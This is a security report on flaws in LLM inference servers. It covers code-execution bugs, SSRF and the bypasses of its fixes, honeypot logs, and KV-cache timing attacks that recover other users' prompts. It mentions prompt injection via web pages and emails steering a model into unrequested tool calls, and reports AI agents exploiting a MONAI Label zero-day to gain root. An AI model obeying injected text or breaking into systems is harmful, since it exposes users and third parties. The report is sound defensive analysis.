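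To exploit the flaw, an attacker had to get the model to write code as an argument to a tool call. That isn't difficult, because models routinely copy text from a prompt into their tool calls, such as when a user asks an assistant to search for a certain phrase. The argument reached `eval()` only if it had no recognized type, but the API lets the caller describe the available tools, so an attacker with direct access could define a tool with such an argument. The model might refuse or alter the text, but the attacker could rephrase the request and try again.

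OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2014* (2026) lists versions 0.10.0 and 0.10.1 as affected, but only if the operator had turned on automatic tool calls and selected this parser. vLLM's developers added the parser in July 2025 and, according to Wiz's *CVE-2025-9141*, disclosed and patched the flaw on August 20, so the flaw was in released versions for only a few weeks.

Red Hat's *CVE-2025-9141* rates the flaw "important" rather than "critical" because an attacker would need valid login credentials, but a vLLM server without an API key doesn't require any. An attacker might not even need access to the API. If an assistant reads web pages or emails, an attacker can put instructions in them, and a model that follows those instructions may write a tool call the user never asked for. The advisory doesn't discuss this route, and no one seems to have tested it against this parser.

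A server therefore has to treat the model's output as untrusted input, even though the text comes from inside the operator's own system. That output depends on the prompt, and in most applications other people supply part of the prompt. Training a model to refuse harmful requests makes an attack less likely to work, but it doesn't guarantee which characters will appear in the output, so the code that reads the output has to be safe for any text. Python's `ast.literal_eval` suits this job because it accepts plain values such as numbers, lists and strings but doesn't call functions.

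### Code execution flaws from October 2026

In October 2026, vuln.today listed three more flaws that could let attackers run code by sending requests to the server, though each requires conditions that many servers don't meet.

CVE-2026-115915 is another flaw in how vLLM opens images. Pillow identifies a picture's format from its contents, and vLLM didn't limit which formats it could choose. An attacker could therefore label an EPS file as PNG, and Pillow would still treat it as EPS. An EPS picture is a small program, which Pillow passes to a separate program, Ghostscript, to run. If the server's version of Ghostscript had a certain flaw from 2024, the file could run commands on the machine. As with the video attack, the flawed code is in other developers' software, which vLLM wrongly exposed to input from strangers.

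vuln.today shows a score of 9.8 for this flaw beside a description that gives 8.1. The lower score seems fairer, since the attack depends on what else is on the machine. The researchers ran a command by calling vLLM's image loader directly. They traced the route from a web request to the loader in the source code but did not test it. Version 0.32.0 fixes the flaw, and a server without Ghostscript should not be vulnerable to the command attack.

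CVE-2026-115912, also fixed in 0.32.0, is the same kind of pickle problem as in the internal sockets, but attackers can reach it through the public API. It affects servers that divide the work among separate parts and keep processed media in shared memory, which is not the default. Requests to these servers can include the location of their media in shared memory. An attacker could forge that location and make a worker unpickle whatever was there, presumably bytes from an earlier request of their own. If the server has accounts, the attacker needs one. The attack works even if the operator has turned off vLLM's setting for insecure serialization, because the shared memory code doesn't check that setting.

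CVE-2026-114053 affects `/tokenize`, a call that shows how vLLM divides text into tokens. From version 0.7.3 until 0.31.0, a request to it could specify which revision of the model's own Python code vLLM should import. The attack works only if the operator has enabled `trust_remote_code` and the attacker can add a revision to the model's repository. Enabling that setting already allows the repository's code to run, but the operator may have reviewed one revision and fixed the server to it. The flaw lets an outsider make the running server import a different one. According to vuln.today's entry for a related flaw, `/tokenize` doesn't check the API key.

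When vuln.today published these entries, it knew of no public exploit for any of the three flaws.

### Where a crash becomes something worse

Most of the vLLM flaws disclosed around the same time let an attacker stop the server but not control it. In a typical case, recorded by the Linux distribution NixOS, an attacker could send thousands of video frames in one request, and vLLM would decode them until it ran out of memory. Version 0.19.0 fixed this flaw.

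Other flaws expose data without code execution. OSV's *CVE-2026-73558* (2026) reports that before vLLM version 0.27.0, a GPU calculation could overflow and give one user all or part of another user's result. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-73560* (2026) describes a loader for one model family that ignored the operator's restrictions on files and web addresses and opened any file the vLLM process could read.

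CVE-2026-116181 involves the tokens at which a request tells the model to stop writing. vLLM used their ID numbers as positions in an array without checking that they were in range. This usually crashed the engine, but in vLLM's newer V2 runner, the component that carries out the model's computations, it could write outside the array and corrupt other data on the GPU. vuln.today scores only the loss of availability, and nobody has shown that an attacker could use the stray write to run code.

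## The LMDeploy image loader flaw, exploited within thirteen hours

On April 22, 2026, someone tried to steal cloud credentials through a flaw in LMDeploy, less than 13 hours after GitHub published an advisory about it. The flaw is a server-side request forgery in the code that downloads images for the model. Sysdig's *CVE-2026-33626* (2026) describes the attempt, which hit a decoy that the cloud-security company had set up with no real credentials on it.

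### How LMDeploy fetched an image

LMDeploy can serve vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures. A chat request can contain text and an `image_url` field with a link to a picture. The server downloads the file, decodes it and gives it to the model along with the text.

LMDeploy fetched images from links with a function called `load_image()`. According to GCVE's *GHSA-6W67-HWM5-92MQ* (2026), a copy of the advisory, the function checked that the link began with "http" and then requested it, even if the address was on the private network or the server itself. By default, LMDeploy also listened on every network interface and required no API key. On a standard installation with a vision-language model, anyone who could reach the API could choose what the server fetched.

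Igor Stepansky of Orca Security, who had also reported SGLang's unsafe sockets, found the flaw. The test in the advisory calls `load_image()` directly and makes it contact a small web server on the same machine. The link contains the words "AWS_SECRET_KEY", which the tester typed in, but no real key. The test proves that LMDeploy would fetch an internal address, but not that the attacker "receives cloud credentials", as the advisory also claims. Credentials arrive as text, which an image decoder should reject, so the attacker would also need a way to retrieve the text, such as an error message that quotes it. Even without the text, according to Sysdig, the reply to a link pointing at a database revealed whether the port was open.

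### What the metadata service can give away

Programs on a cloud machine often need other cloud services, such as the storage that holds the model. On AWS, an operator can give the machine a role, which is a set of permissions. The instance metadata service then provides temporary keys with those permissions, so the operator doesn't have to store permanent keys on the machine. But the older version of the service gives the keys to any program on the machine that requests them, including an inference server following a stranger's link.

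The damage depends on what the role permits. Sysdig says that GPU machines running vision-language models typically have broad roles that give access to model files, training data and often other accounts, though it gives no figures. If the role can only read one publicly available model, the keys are of little use to an attacker.

With the older version, IMDSv1, a program gets keys by sending ordinary GET requests, the kind a browser sends to open a page. `load_image()` sends GET requests too. The newer version, IMDSv2, adds a session token:

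1. The program sends a PUT request to ask for a token.
2. The metadata service returns one.
3. The program includes the token in a header of each later request.

An attacker exploiting LMDeploy's flaw controls only the address. They can't change the GET request to a PUT or add a header, so they can't obtain or use a token. This protection works only if the operator makes tokens compulsory, because the older version otherwise keeps working. Sysdig also recommends limiting the token reply to one network hop, which stops it from reaching a container on the machine's default bridge network.

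Tokens protect only the metadata service, so an attacker could still use the image loader to probe databases and control panels. Tokens also don't stop an attacker who can run code on the server, because that attacker can send the PUT request.

### Ten requests to a decoy

Sysdig's honeypot was a decoy machine with no legitimate users, so any request to it was suspicious. The company set up a vulnerable copy of LMDeploy on it shortly after the advisory appeared. Starting at 03:35 UTC on April 22, a visitor from a Hong Kong address sent it ten requests over about eight and a half minutes.

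| Time (UTC) | What the visitor requested | Likely purpose |
|---|---|---|
| 03:35:22 | The metadata service, through an image link | Find cloud credentials |
| 03:37:45 | The server's own Redis port, through an image link | Check for Redis, a database often used for caching |
| 03:41:07 | An outside callback site, through an image link | Confirm that the server follows links and can reach the internet |
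| By 03:41:58 | The front page, the list of API calls and a chat without an image | Learn what the server offers |
| 03:42:35 | A call that disconnects one engine from another | Test the controls for multi-engine serving |
| 03:43:17 to 03:43:53 | Port 8080, MySQL's port and port 80 on the server itself, through image links | Look for other internal services |

Sysdig reports no theft. The visitor's first request would probably not have produced keys even on a real server, because that AWS address normally returns only the name of the machine's role. Getting the keys takes a second request that includes the name, and the visitor never sent one. The call to disconnect an engine had an empty body and named no engine, so it is unlikely to have disconnected anything.

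That call belongs to LMDeploy's `/distserve/` family, through which attackers could also reach the pickle flaw reported three months later. In November, OffSeq's *CVE-2026-137657* (2026) described a call in the same family that let strangers use up the server's memory.

Sysdig stresses that no public exploit existed on GitHub or in the major exploit collections, and suggests that language models now help attackers turn advisories into exploits. This attacker hardly needed such help, because the advisory included a complete sample request, and the attacker's first request used the same model name and metadata address. An assessment in MITRE's *CVE-2026-33626* (2026), dated less than three hours after GitHub's publication, already lists a proof of concept. Sysdig also attributes the last three probes to a script, but they were 17 to 19 seconds apart, so a person could have sent them by hand.

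Sysdig's figure of 12 hours and 31 minutes counts from April 21, when GitHub added the advisory to its main advisory page. LMDeploy's developers had published it in their own repository on April 18, about three and a half days before the attempt. Sysdig uses the later date because there is no easy way to search advisories in individual repositories. Someone watching LMDeploy's repository could have attacked earlier, and a decoy set up after publication may have missed them.

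One honeypot is enough to show that somebody tried the flaw on a machine they found on the internet, and how soon, so a monthly patching schedule is too slow for a server like this. We can't tell from it how many real servers the same person tried, whether any leaked credentials, or how quickly attackers usually move. The source address doesn't identify the attacker either, because it could belong to a proxy or rented machine. The Hacker News (2026) reported "active exploitation in the wild", but the published evidence is one session against one decoy. Sysdig, which sells tools for detecting such requests, advises operators of exposed servers to assume a breach and replace their credentials, which is a sensible precaution.

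### Which versions were vulnerable

The Hacker News listed versions 0.12.0 and earlier as affected. That limit probably comes from the original advisory in LMDeploy's repository, since a copy, InternLM's *LMdeploy VL Module SSRF Vulnerability and Fix*, has the same limit in its version field. The advisory's text, however, lists every version before 0.12.3 as affected. GitHub's reviewed edition and OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2607* (2026) both list 0.12.2 as the last vulnerable release. Versions 0.12.1 and 0.12.2 are therefore vulnerable, and an operator who relied on the news report could have left either one running.

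### A redirect around LMDeploy's check

Version 0.12.3 added a check that looks up the address behind a link and refuses any that isn't public. George Chen found a way around it, which OX Security's *CVE-2026-63764* explains:

1. The attacker sends a link to a public website they control.
2. LMDeploy looks up the site's address, finds that it is public and requests the file.
3. The website replies with a redirect, the standard web message that a file has moved, and gives an internal address as the new location.
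4. LMDeploy's download library follows the redirect automatically, without repeating the check.

Chen reported this on June 12, 2026, got no answer, and published it on July 18. The developers fixed the code two days later, and LMDeploy now checks the address at every redirect. OX Security reproduced both the attack and the fix, and quotes a severity score of 9.2, based mainly on an attacker altering data. VulnCheck's *LMDeploy Server-Side Request Forgery via HTTP Redirect Bypass* gives 7.7, based on exposure of data in other systems, which fits a flaw that mostly lets an attacker read data.

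A server that checks every redirect may still be vulnerable to DNS rebinding. If it looks up a domain name once for the check and again for the download, an attacker who runs the domain can give a public address the first time and an internal one the second. The sample fix in the original advisory has this weakness because it checks the domain name and then leaves the download library to look it up again. To prevent this, the server has to connect to the exact address it checked. Rules that stop the machine from opening internal connections, covered in a later section, work even when the check fails.

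### The same flaw in vLLM

vLLM had the same problem half a year earlier. OSV's *GHSA-3f6c-7fw2-ppm4* (2025) explains that its media loader fetched links to any host, including internal ones. The advisory is especially concerned about llm-d, a system for running vLLM on a cluster, where an attacker could make vLLM call an internal service and report false figures for KV cache use. The cluster might then add or remove servers for no reason.

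vLLM's developers addressed the flaw by adding an option, `--allowed-media-domains`, that lets operators list the sites vLLM may download from. This list is stricter than LMDeploy's ban on internal addresses, but the operator has to supply it. A scanner that checks only the version number will report a server as fixed even if its operator never set the option.

Attackers could get past the list because vLLM checked links with one piece of software and downloaded them with another. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2020* (2026) traces the problem to backslashes, which the two interpreted differently. An attacker could write a link that passed the check as a permitted site but made vLLM connect to an internal machine.

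vLLM's developers fixed this by making the check use urllib3, the parser behind their ordinary download library. But vLLM also has an asynchronous loader, which can wait for several downloads at once, and it relies on a different parser called yarl. According to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-3411* (2026), the two disagreed about links that contain a permitted site, a backslash, an @ sign and then another site. urllib3 took the permitted site as the host and everything after it as the path to a file. yarl took the permitted site as a username, which web addresses can include before an @ sign, and connected to the other site. vLLM could have avoided the disagreement by building the download request from the parts it had checked, instead of handing the user's original text to another parser.

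A separate tool for processing requests in batches had no check at all, according to NVD's *CVE-2026-34753 Detail*.

| Flaw in vLLM | Why internal addresses got through | Fixed in |
|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-6242 | No limit on hosts | 0.11.0, if the operator sets a list |
| CVE-2026-24779 | Check and download read the link differently | 0.14.1 |
| CVE-2026-25960 | The same, in the asynchronous loader | 0.17.0 |
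| CVE-2026-34753 | Batch tool skipped the check | 0.19.0 |

OSV lists only 0.15.1 and 0.16.0 as affected by CVE-2026-25960. That range probably starts too late, since the incomplete repair was already in 0.14.1.

### Scans and attempts on other decoys

Sysdig recorded attempted exploitation of the LMDeploy flaw, meaning that someone sent a request designed to trigger it. Reports of "attacks" on AI servers can also refer to scanning, in which someone looks for servers and finds out what they run, or compromise, in which the attacker obtains data or runs code.

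In a larger study, *OllamaDrama*, Elzer, Johansen and Vasilomanolakis (2026) built a decoy that imitates Ollama, a popular program for running language models on one's own hardware. They placed two copies in a commercial cloud and two on a university network. Over 84 days in the summer of 2026, the four decoys logged 290,887 requests from 2,793 addresses. Most came from automated tools that looked for servers and listed their models. A few visitors tried to reach internal addresses, run commands or install cryptocurrency miners.

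The total makes the activity look more widespread than it was. One address sent 63,690 requests, more than a fifth of the total, while the median address sent two or three to a decoy. About 65 percent of the addresses contacted only one of the four decoys. The decoys had no model behind them and could not run an attacker's code, so the study recorded attempts but could not measure how often they would have worked.

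### Confirmed break-ins

There appears to be no public account of a confirmed break-in through a flaw in TorchServe, Triton, vLLM, SGLang, TensorRT-LLM or LMDeploy. The Metasploit module for TorchServe made an attack easy, but it doesn't show that anyone carried one out. LMDeploy's image flaw was not in CISA's catalog of exploited vulnerabilities when Sysdig published its account.

The closest confirmed case involves GPUStack, a program that manages vLLM and SGLang servers across a group of machines. Cornelißen (2026) explains in *GPUStack-Lücke macht Angreifer zum Admin* that GPUStack treated every request from its own machine as coming from the administrator. Operators often forward outside traffic through a web proxy on the same machine, which made requests from the internet look local. An attacker could also make a request look local by forging a header. The project's advisory describes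 a real attack on version 2.1.1, in which intruders used administrator rights to add their own inference backends, which opened reverse shells.

GPUStack's developers released the fix in June 2026 and the advisory in July, but the flaw entered NVD only on November 4, so operators who waited for an NVD entry went three months without a warning. CISA added the flaw to the catalog on November 9. Lee (2026) reports in *Weekly Security Brief* that CISA gave US federal agencies three days to act.

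Another break-in involved MONAI Label, an open-source medical imaging AI application. According to The Hacker News' *Hackers Exploit N-able MailAssure Flaw While AI Agents Exploit MONAI Label Zero-Day* (2026), Amazon traced it to a suspected China-linked operator who gave AI agents a list of addresses, mostly at East Asian universities, and told them to get a command shell. The agents found a previously unknown path traversal flaw in MONAI Label and exploited it in about 11 minutes. In a later session, they used it to plant a file that Python loads at startup, then called the application's training function to start a new Python process, which gave them root access. In the same campaign, the agents failed to guess their way into a GPU server at another university. Quick patching would not have stopped the MONAI Label attack, because no advisory or patch existed yet.

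*MLflow Vulnerability Exploited for Cloud Credential Theft* (Arghire, 2026) reports that attackers stole credentials and secrets, as Sysdig's visitor was trying to do, through a server-side request forgery flaw in MLflow, a platform for managing machine-learning projects. CISA added that flaw to its catalog in August 2026.

Some entries in the catalog concern components that inference servers share with other software. On September 2, CISA listed a flaw in the web framework Starlette. According to Forkast, Starlette underlies both vLLM and LiteLLM, a gateway that passes requests to AI models. Capstone Technologies Group's *LiteLLM Gateway Flaws Let Attackers Deploy XMRig on AI Infrastructure* reports Microsoft's finding that attackers used this flaw and another to install cryptocurrency miners and steal API keys. Those attacks were on LiteLLM, so the catalog entry is not evidence that anyone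 has used the Starlette flaw against vLLM.

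## Prompt leaks through the shared cache of vLLM

An attacker can learn what other people sent to a server by timing its replies, without breaking into it. vLLM and similar engines keep the KV cache of earlier prompts and reuse it when a new prompt begins with the same text. This is called prefix caching. It makes the reply start sooner, so a fast start can reveal that someone else recently sent that text. Another kind of cache flaw gives two different inputs the same cache key, so the engine answers one user with results computed from another user's input.

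### How vLLM reuses a prompt

vLLM divides a prompt into blocks of 16 tokens and stores the KV cache for each block under a key. It computes the key from the block's own tokens and the key of the block before it. Two prompts can therefore share stored blocks only up to the first block in which they differ.

Suppose Alice sends a prompt of 80 tokens, which fills five blocks. Bob then sends an 80-token prompt whose first 50 tokens match Alice's. His first three blocks (48 tokens) are identical to hers, so vLLM reuses them. The fourth block contains the first difference, so vLLM has to compute that block and the fifth, a total of 32 tokens instead of 80.

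Sun and Xiao (2026), in *Where the Savings Go*, measured a saving of about 68 milliseconds for 1,024 shared tokens, with an 8-billion-parameter model on one NVIDIA L40S GPU. At that rate, Bob's reply would start about 3 milliseconds sooner, a difference that ordinary variation in network speed could easily hide. A shared text of 4,096 tokens, such as a long document, saves about 300 milliseconds.

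### Guessing a prompt block by block

To find out whether someone recently sent a certain text, an attacker sends the same text, asks for only one token of output and times the reply. The attacker can also try to discover text they don't yet know:

1. They start with text the victim probably used, such as an application's standard instructions, and confirm that it is in the cache.
2. They add a guess for the next block and send the longer prompt.
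3. If the reply comes sooner than it would with random text in that block, the guess was right. The attacker keeps it and moves on to the next block.
4. If not, they try another guess.

The block size makes this difficult because the attacker has to guess all 16 tokens in a block at once. With ten plausible choices for each token, a block has 10¹⁶ possible combinations. If the engine shared its cache token by token, the attacker would need at most 160 guesses. But the attacker may already know most of the text in a block. If only a four-digit number is missing, 10,000 guesses cover every possibility.

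The attacker also can't confirm a measurement just by repeating it. Their first guess is now in the cache, so the second attempt will be fast whether or not anyone else sent the text.

### vLLM's advisory

vLLM's developers disclosed this timing difference in May 2025 as CVE-2025-46570. Corgea's *Potential Timing Side-Channel Vulnerability in vLLM’s Chunk-Based Prefix Caching*, a copy of their advisory, reports that the differences in their tests were "significant enough to be recognized and exploited".

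OSV's *CVE-2025-46570* (2025) lists every version before 0.9.0 as affected and gives a severity score of only 2.6. The score is based on the assumptions that the attack is difficult, requires an account and some action by the victim, and exposes little information. A score this low is reasonable for an attack that confirms one known text, but it seems too low for a server whose users enter medical details into a known form.

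CERT.dk's *GHSA-4qjh-9fv9-r85r* (2025) links to the code change that fixed the flaw. That change appears to have introduced the cache salt, an optional value in a request that vLLM mixes into the key of the first block. Requests with different salts can't share blocks, but requests without a salt still share a cache. As with vLLM's list of permitted download sites, upgrading alone therefore doesn't protect a server. Sun and Xiao carried out their attack on version 0.26, long after the fix.

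### Recovering whole prompts from SGLang

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) presented the PromptPeek attack in *I Know What You Asked* at the NDSS security conference. They tested it on SGLang because its developers had described their cache sharing in more detail than vLLM's developers, who were still working on theirs. SGLang shared its cache token by token and, by default, served the waiting requests with the longest cached prefix first. A correct guess therefore changed the order of the replies, which is easier to observe than a tiny delay.

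PromptPeek uses a language model on the attacker's own machine to suggest likely next tokens. The attacker sends a group of identical dummy requests that end in a very unlikely token, then the guesses, then more of the same dummies. Once the first dummies have run, the later dummies and a correct guess match the cache through their last token. The correct guess comes back between the two groups of dummies, while wrong guesses come back after both.

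The researchers ran a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on one A100 GPU. In the hardest test, the attacker knew nothing about the prompts in advance.

| Source of the prompts | Recovered in full | Recovered in part | Not recovered | Average guesses per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PromptBase, a prompt marketplace | 56 | 102 | 22 | 212 |
| Role-playing instructions | 120 | 33 | 0 | 126 |
| Short instructions | 899 | 101 | 0 | 172 |

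The 95 percent success rate reported for this test includes partial recoveries. PromptPeek recovered fewer than a third of the PromptBase prompts in full, partly because their typos, emojis and odd layouts were hard to predict.

An attacker who knew the template needed far fewer guesses. For one fitness prompt, 60 guesses revealed a user's gender, age, weight and height. But these counts exclude the dummy requests. The server handled up to 16 requests at a time, and the method needs more than 16 dummies on each side of the guesses, so the total traffic must have been many times greater.

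PromptPeek worked equally well with up to 200 simulated users. With more users, their requests filled the GPU's memory and pushed out the victim's prompt before the attacker could finish. But 200 users together sent less than one request per second, so the load on the server was fairly light.

PromptPeek would not work on vLLM without changes, because vLLM serves requests in order of arrival and shares only whole blocks. According to Sun and Xiao, SGLang now also serves requests in order of arrival by default.

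### Sharing between customers of commercial APIs

In September and October 2024, Gu, Li and colleagues tested 17 companies that sell access to models (*Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, 2025). They sent a prompt of 5,000 random letters from one account, then sent a prompt with the same first 95 percent from a second account and timed the reply. They compared 250 such times with 250 times for entirely new prompts, and counted only differences that would arise by chance less than once in 100 million tests.

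Researchers detected caching at eight companies, seven of which shared a cache between unrelated customers. OpenAI was one of the seven, but only for a text embedding model. At least five companies made changes after the researchers contacted them.

Gu and colleagues could not recover other people's prompts token by token because they couldn't reliably detect one additional cached token and their own guesses contaminated the cache. Even detecting a known text became harder as prompts got shorter, and accuracy fell toward chance well below 1,000 tokens. *The Early Bird Catches the Leak* (2024) had recovered 91.5 percent of tokens in a simulation, but Gu and colleagues doubted such earlier results because that attack ran without network delays and cleared the cache between measurements.

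A year later, Fahey (2026) found in *CacheProbe* that OpenAI, Groq and Fireworks kept the caches of different accounts apart. This protection failed for requests sent through OpenRouter, a gateway that by default forwards its customers' requests under its own accounts, so the model companies treated all of its customers as one. At Groq, one OpenRouter customer's prompts consistently produced cache hits for another. An attacker wouldn't have needed to time the replies, because Groq reports how many tokens came from the cache.

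At OpenAI, 4.8 percent of the requests in this test hit another customer's cached prompt. Even this low rate is evidence of sharing, since two random prompts of this length would not match by accident. The sharing stopped when customers used OpenRouter with their own accounts at the model companies.

### Noise and load

Reply times on a busy server may vary too much for these attacks to work. Abu Bakar (2026), in *Characterizing Contention-Induced Reliability Collapse in KV-Cache Timing Side Channels*, tested this on a vLLM server with real users. Without added traffic, a cached prompt got a faster reply than an uncached one in 69.5 percent of pairs. With extra requests running about 60 percent of the time, the figure fell to 52.5 percent, close to the 50 percent expected by chance.

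Abu Bakar calculates that a majority vote over nine pairs would raise these figures to 89.5 and 56.2 percent. A real attacker could rarely combine measurements this way, because the first guess puts the text in the cache. Abu Bakar still warns against relying on load for defense, since the attacker can wait for a quiet period.

Sun and Xiao found a way around the noise. vLLM works through its queue in steps, each with room for a fixed number of tokens (2,048 by default on their GPU). If a guessed text is already in the cache, vLLM skips it, and every request behind it moves forward. The attacker can detect this shift without timing the reply to the guess:

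1. The attacker sends a quick burst of short requests, then the guess, then more short requests. Each asks for one token of output.
2. Requests that finish in the same step come back together, so the attacker can see which ones shared a step.
3. The requests before the guess show how much of the attacker's text fits into a step. Those after it show whether the guess took up any room.

Sun and Xiao replayed traffic from Microsoft's Azure cloud on one server, at up to half its capacity. They measured the attack's advantage, which is the share of cached texts it reports as cached minus the share of uncached texts it reports as cached. Perfect detection scores 1, and random guessing scores 0. With one attempt per text, the attack scored at least 0.98 for texts of 256 tokens or more. Timing the reply to the guess instead scored between −0.03 and 0.19 for a text of 1,024 tokens, at a quarter and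 half of capacity.

Each attempt took from 20 requests for a long text to 176 for a short one. The advantage ranged from 0.66 to 0.98 at three quarters of capacity, mainly because the victim's text had sometimes already left the cache. It was 0.60 to 0.71 for texts of 1,024 tokens with four servers behind a router. Sun and Xiao didn't test a commercial service. Their results show that moderate load doesn't protect a long text on a single vLLM server, but heavy load or many servers may.

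### Prompts that nobody can guess

The objection that attackers can't guess most prompts is stronger. Sun and Xiao's attack confirms a text the attacker already has but doesn't reconstruct an unknown one, so an original email of several hundred words should be safe from it.

Testing a long list of candidates also produces false alarms. In the load tests, Sun and Xiao's attack wrongly reported an uncached text as cached in one of 782 trials. They calculate that if one candidate in 100 is in the cache, a positive result is correct at least 62 percent of the time. If one in 1,000 is, that minimum drops to 14 percent.

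The danger is greatest when the attacker has only a few possibilities to consider. In another test, an assistant looked up passages from Wikipedia to answer a victim's question, and the attacker had to work out which of four passages it had retrieved first. The attacker chose correctly 97 percent of the time on an idle server and 85 percent of the time on a server at half capacity. The attacker had to know when the victim asked the question. On a company's internal assistant, the retrieved document could reveal what a colleague was asking about.

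### Different inputs with the same cache key

Timing leaks occur even when the cache works correctly. In a collision, two different blocks get the same key, so the engine reuses results computed from the wrong input.

vLLM's versions up to 0.7.1, according to GCVE's *PYSEC-2025-62*, had a flaw of this kind (CVE-2025-25183). vLLM computed its cache keys with `hash()`, a fast function built into Python that isn't designed to withstand deliberate attacks. The first block has no earlier key, so vLLM used Python's empty value, `None`, in its place. NVD's *CVE-2025-25183* explains that Python 3.12 gave `None` a fixed hash, which made the keys predictable. An attacker who knew a prompt in use could search on their own machine for a different text with the same key, then send it to the server first. The victim's answer would then be based partly on the attacker's text.

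An accidental collision is very unlikely. CIRCL's *GHSA-rm76-4mrf-v9r8* (2025), a copy of the advisory, estimates one collision per trillion requests for a cache of 50,000 prompts with an average length of 300. If the length is in tokens, each prompt has about 19 blocks, and the cache holds about 950,000 keys. A new prompt looks up 19 keys, each with 2⁶⁴ possible values, so the chance of a false match is about 19 × 950,000 / 2⁶⁴, or one in a trillion. OSV's *CVE-2025-25183* (2025) gives the flaw a score of 2.6.

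LMCache, the cache server with the code-execution flaw described earlier, had a collision problem that needs no attacker. When a prompt contains an image, LMCache puts a number derived from the image's identifier into the cache key. VulDB's *Submit #831641*, the original report of CVE-2026-10813, shows that LMCache kept only 16 bits of the identifier, which allows just 65,536 different numbers. For n distinct images, the chance that at least two share a number is approximately:

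1 − e^(−n(n − 1) / (2 × 65,536))

The chance of a collision passes 50 percent with 302 images and reaches 90 percent with about 550. So few images are enough because any image can collide with any other, and 302 images form more than 45,000 pairs.

A collision causes harm only if the text before the two images is also the same, which is common in applications that begin every request with the same instructions. The model may then describe another user's picture, hence the report's warning about leaks between users.

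In July 2026, OSV's *CVE-2026-10813* (2026) listed versions up to 0.4.6 as affected and noted that a fix was awaiting acceptance. By late October, OSV had extended the range to 0.5.4. The severity score is only 1.1, based on an attack that is difficult, requires local access and causes no loss of confidentiality. That seems too low for a busy image service, where ordinary users could trigger collisions by chance. OffSeq's *CVE-2026-10813* (2026) lists a public proof of concept but no reported attacks.

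### Salts, stronger hashes and their cost

Stronger hashes prevent collisions with little extra computation. With a good 256-bit hash, it would take roughly 2¹²⁸ items to reach an even chance of a collision. Computing such a hash for a block should take microseconds, while processing a long prompt takes many milliseconds of GPU time. However, a stronger hash doesn't prevent timing leaks, because identical texts still get identical keys.

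Giving each user a separate secret salt stops the timing attack, because one user's guesses can no longer match another user's blocks. The application or gateway should set the salt, because an attacker who can choose their own salt and learns a victim's could use the victim's. Any additional cache behind the engine also has to include the salt in its keys. Sun and Xiao cite research on a shared cache that left the salt out and leaked again.

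Salting prevents users from reusing one another's cached work. Suppose 100 customers use an assistant with 1,024 tokens of standard instructions. With a shared cache, the server computes the instructions once, in about 68 milliseconds. With a salt for each customer, it computes them 100 times, which takes about 6.8 seconds of GPU time. Each customer waits longer only for the first request, as long as their copy stays in memory. Memory may be the bigger problem. Wu and colleagues put the KV cache at roughly one megabyte per token, or about a gigabyte for each copy of the instructions, although many newer models need much less.

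Gu and colleagues expect separate caches to keep most of the benefit because different users rarely send the same long text. That is plausible for a general chatbot but not for the assistant in this example. *Selective KV-Cache Sharing to Mitigate Timing Side-Channels in LLM Inference* (2025) proposes sharing only text that a detector considers harmless. According to Abu Bakar's summary, this cut the added delay before the first token from about 50 percent to 12 percent on a model with 235 billion parameters.

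*Governing the KV Cache* (2026) suggests applying the salt only after the shared template. Everyone can then reuse the standard instructions, and an attacker can learn only that someone used them. This works well if the instructions aren't secret.

Other designs keep a shared cache but try to limit or hide what attackers can learn from it. *CacheSolidarity* (2026) isolates a text after suspicious reuse, but Sun and Xiao could detect the first reuse, before the system reacted. Delaying cached replies until they look uncached doesn't hide the shift in the requests behind them. Random delays would have to average between 0.15 and 4.9 seconds per reply to reduce the attacker's advantage to 0.1.

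Sun and Xiao also prove that whenever a user's requests run faster because of text someone else sent, the user can detect that text. An operator who wants no leakage can still save GPU time by sharing the cache, but replies can't be any faster as a result.

Operators therefore have to decide which users trust one another, and share a cache only within those groups. A separate salt for each account is enough if each account belongs to one person or to a team whose members have no secrets from one another. Such salts would not have protected OpenRouter's customers, because the model companies saw them all as a single account.

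## How inference server flaws reached Amazon, Google and other cloud services

Many companies run inference servers on machines they rent from Amazon, Google or Microsoft, often with software the cloud provider has packaged. A flaw in TorchServe or vLLM can therefore expose cloud customers. How exposed they are, and who has to fix the flaw, depends on how much of running the server they have handed to the provider.

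### Three ways to run a model in the cloud

A customer can rent machines and install the server on them. On AWS these are usually EC2 virtual machines, sometimes grouped under the container services ECS or EKS. The customer chooses the server's version, decides which ports are open and installs every patch.

A deep learning container saves some of that work. It is a ready-made image from the provider that contains an inference server, a framework such as PyTorch and the GPU libraries it needs. The provider chooses the versions and publishes a new image when one needs a fix. But the customer runs the container and controls its ports, and the old software keeps running until the customer deploys the new image. Google divides responsibility the same way for its ready-made virtual machines. When a flaw turned up in a common image library in 2023, Google updated its published machine images and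 told customers to make sure they were using the latest versions, according to Google Cloud's *Security bulletins*.

Amazon's SageMaker and Google's Vertex AI (now called Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform) both offer managed endpoints. The customer supplies a model and gets an address for sending requests to it. The provider runs the machines and controls which of the server's ports outsiders can reach.

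| | Self-managed server | Deep learning container | Managed endpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the server's version | Customer | Provider builds the image, customer picks one | Provider, or customer if they pick the image |
| Who controls the network | Customer | Customer | Mostly the provider |
| Who applies a patch | Customer | Provider publishes it, customer deploys it | Provider for the machines, sometimes customer for the image |

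The last column has exceptions because "managed" covers several products. AWS's *Releases* lists a vLLM image "built to be used only on AWS SageMaker", and the image's name includes the vLLM version. A customer who picks that image gets a managed endpoint but also chooses which version of vLLM runs on it.

An AWS bulletin (2026) on two flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, shows how AWS and its customers divide the work of patching. In May 2026, AWS was moving SageMaker to patched machines itself, but customers who had started their own machines from one of Amazon's deep learning images for its Neuron chips had to launch new ones from the updated image.

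### ShellTorch in Amazon's and Google's images

TorchServe's open management port reached many cloud customers through ready-made containers. Amazon's inference containers for PyTorch 1.13.1, 2.0.0 and 2.0.1 were affected if AWS released them before September 11, 2023. Google confirmed that its prebuilt PyTorch containers had the same open port. Oligo Security also found the unsafe default in KServe, an open-source system for serving models, and in TorchServe configurations for the container services of Google, Microsoft and Amazon.

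Amazon updated its images on September 12, 15 days after TorchServe 0.8.2 came out, but didn't publish its advisory until October 2. During those 20 days, customers who happened to deploy the newest image got the update, but Amazon had not told the others that they needed it. Providers often delay such notices to avoid alerting attackers.

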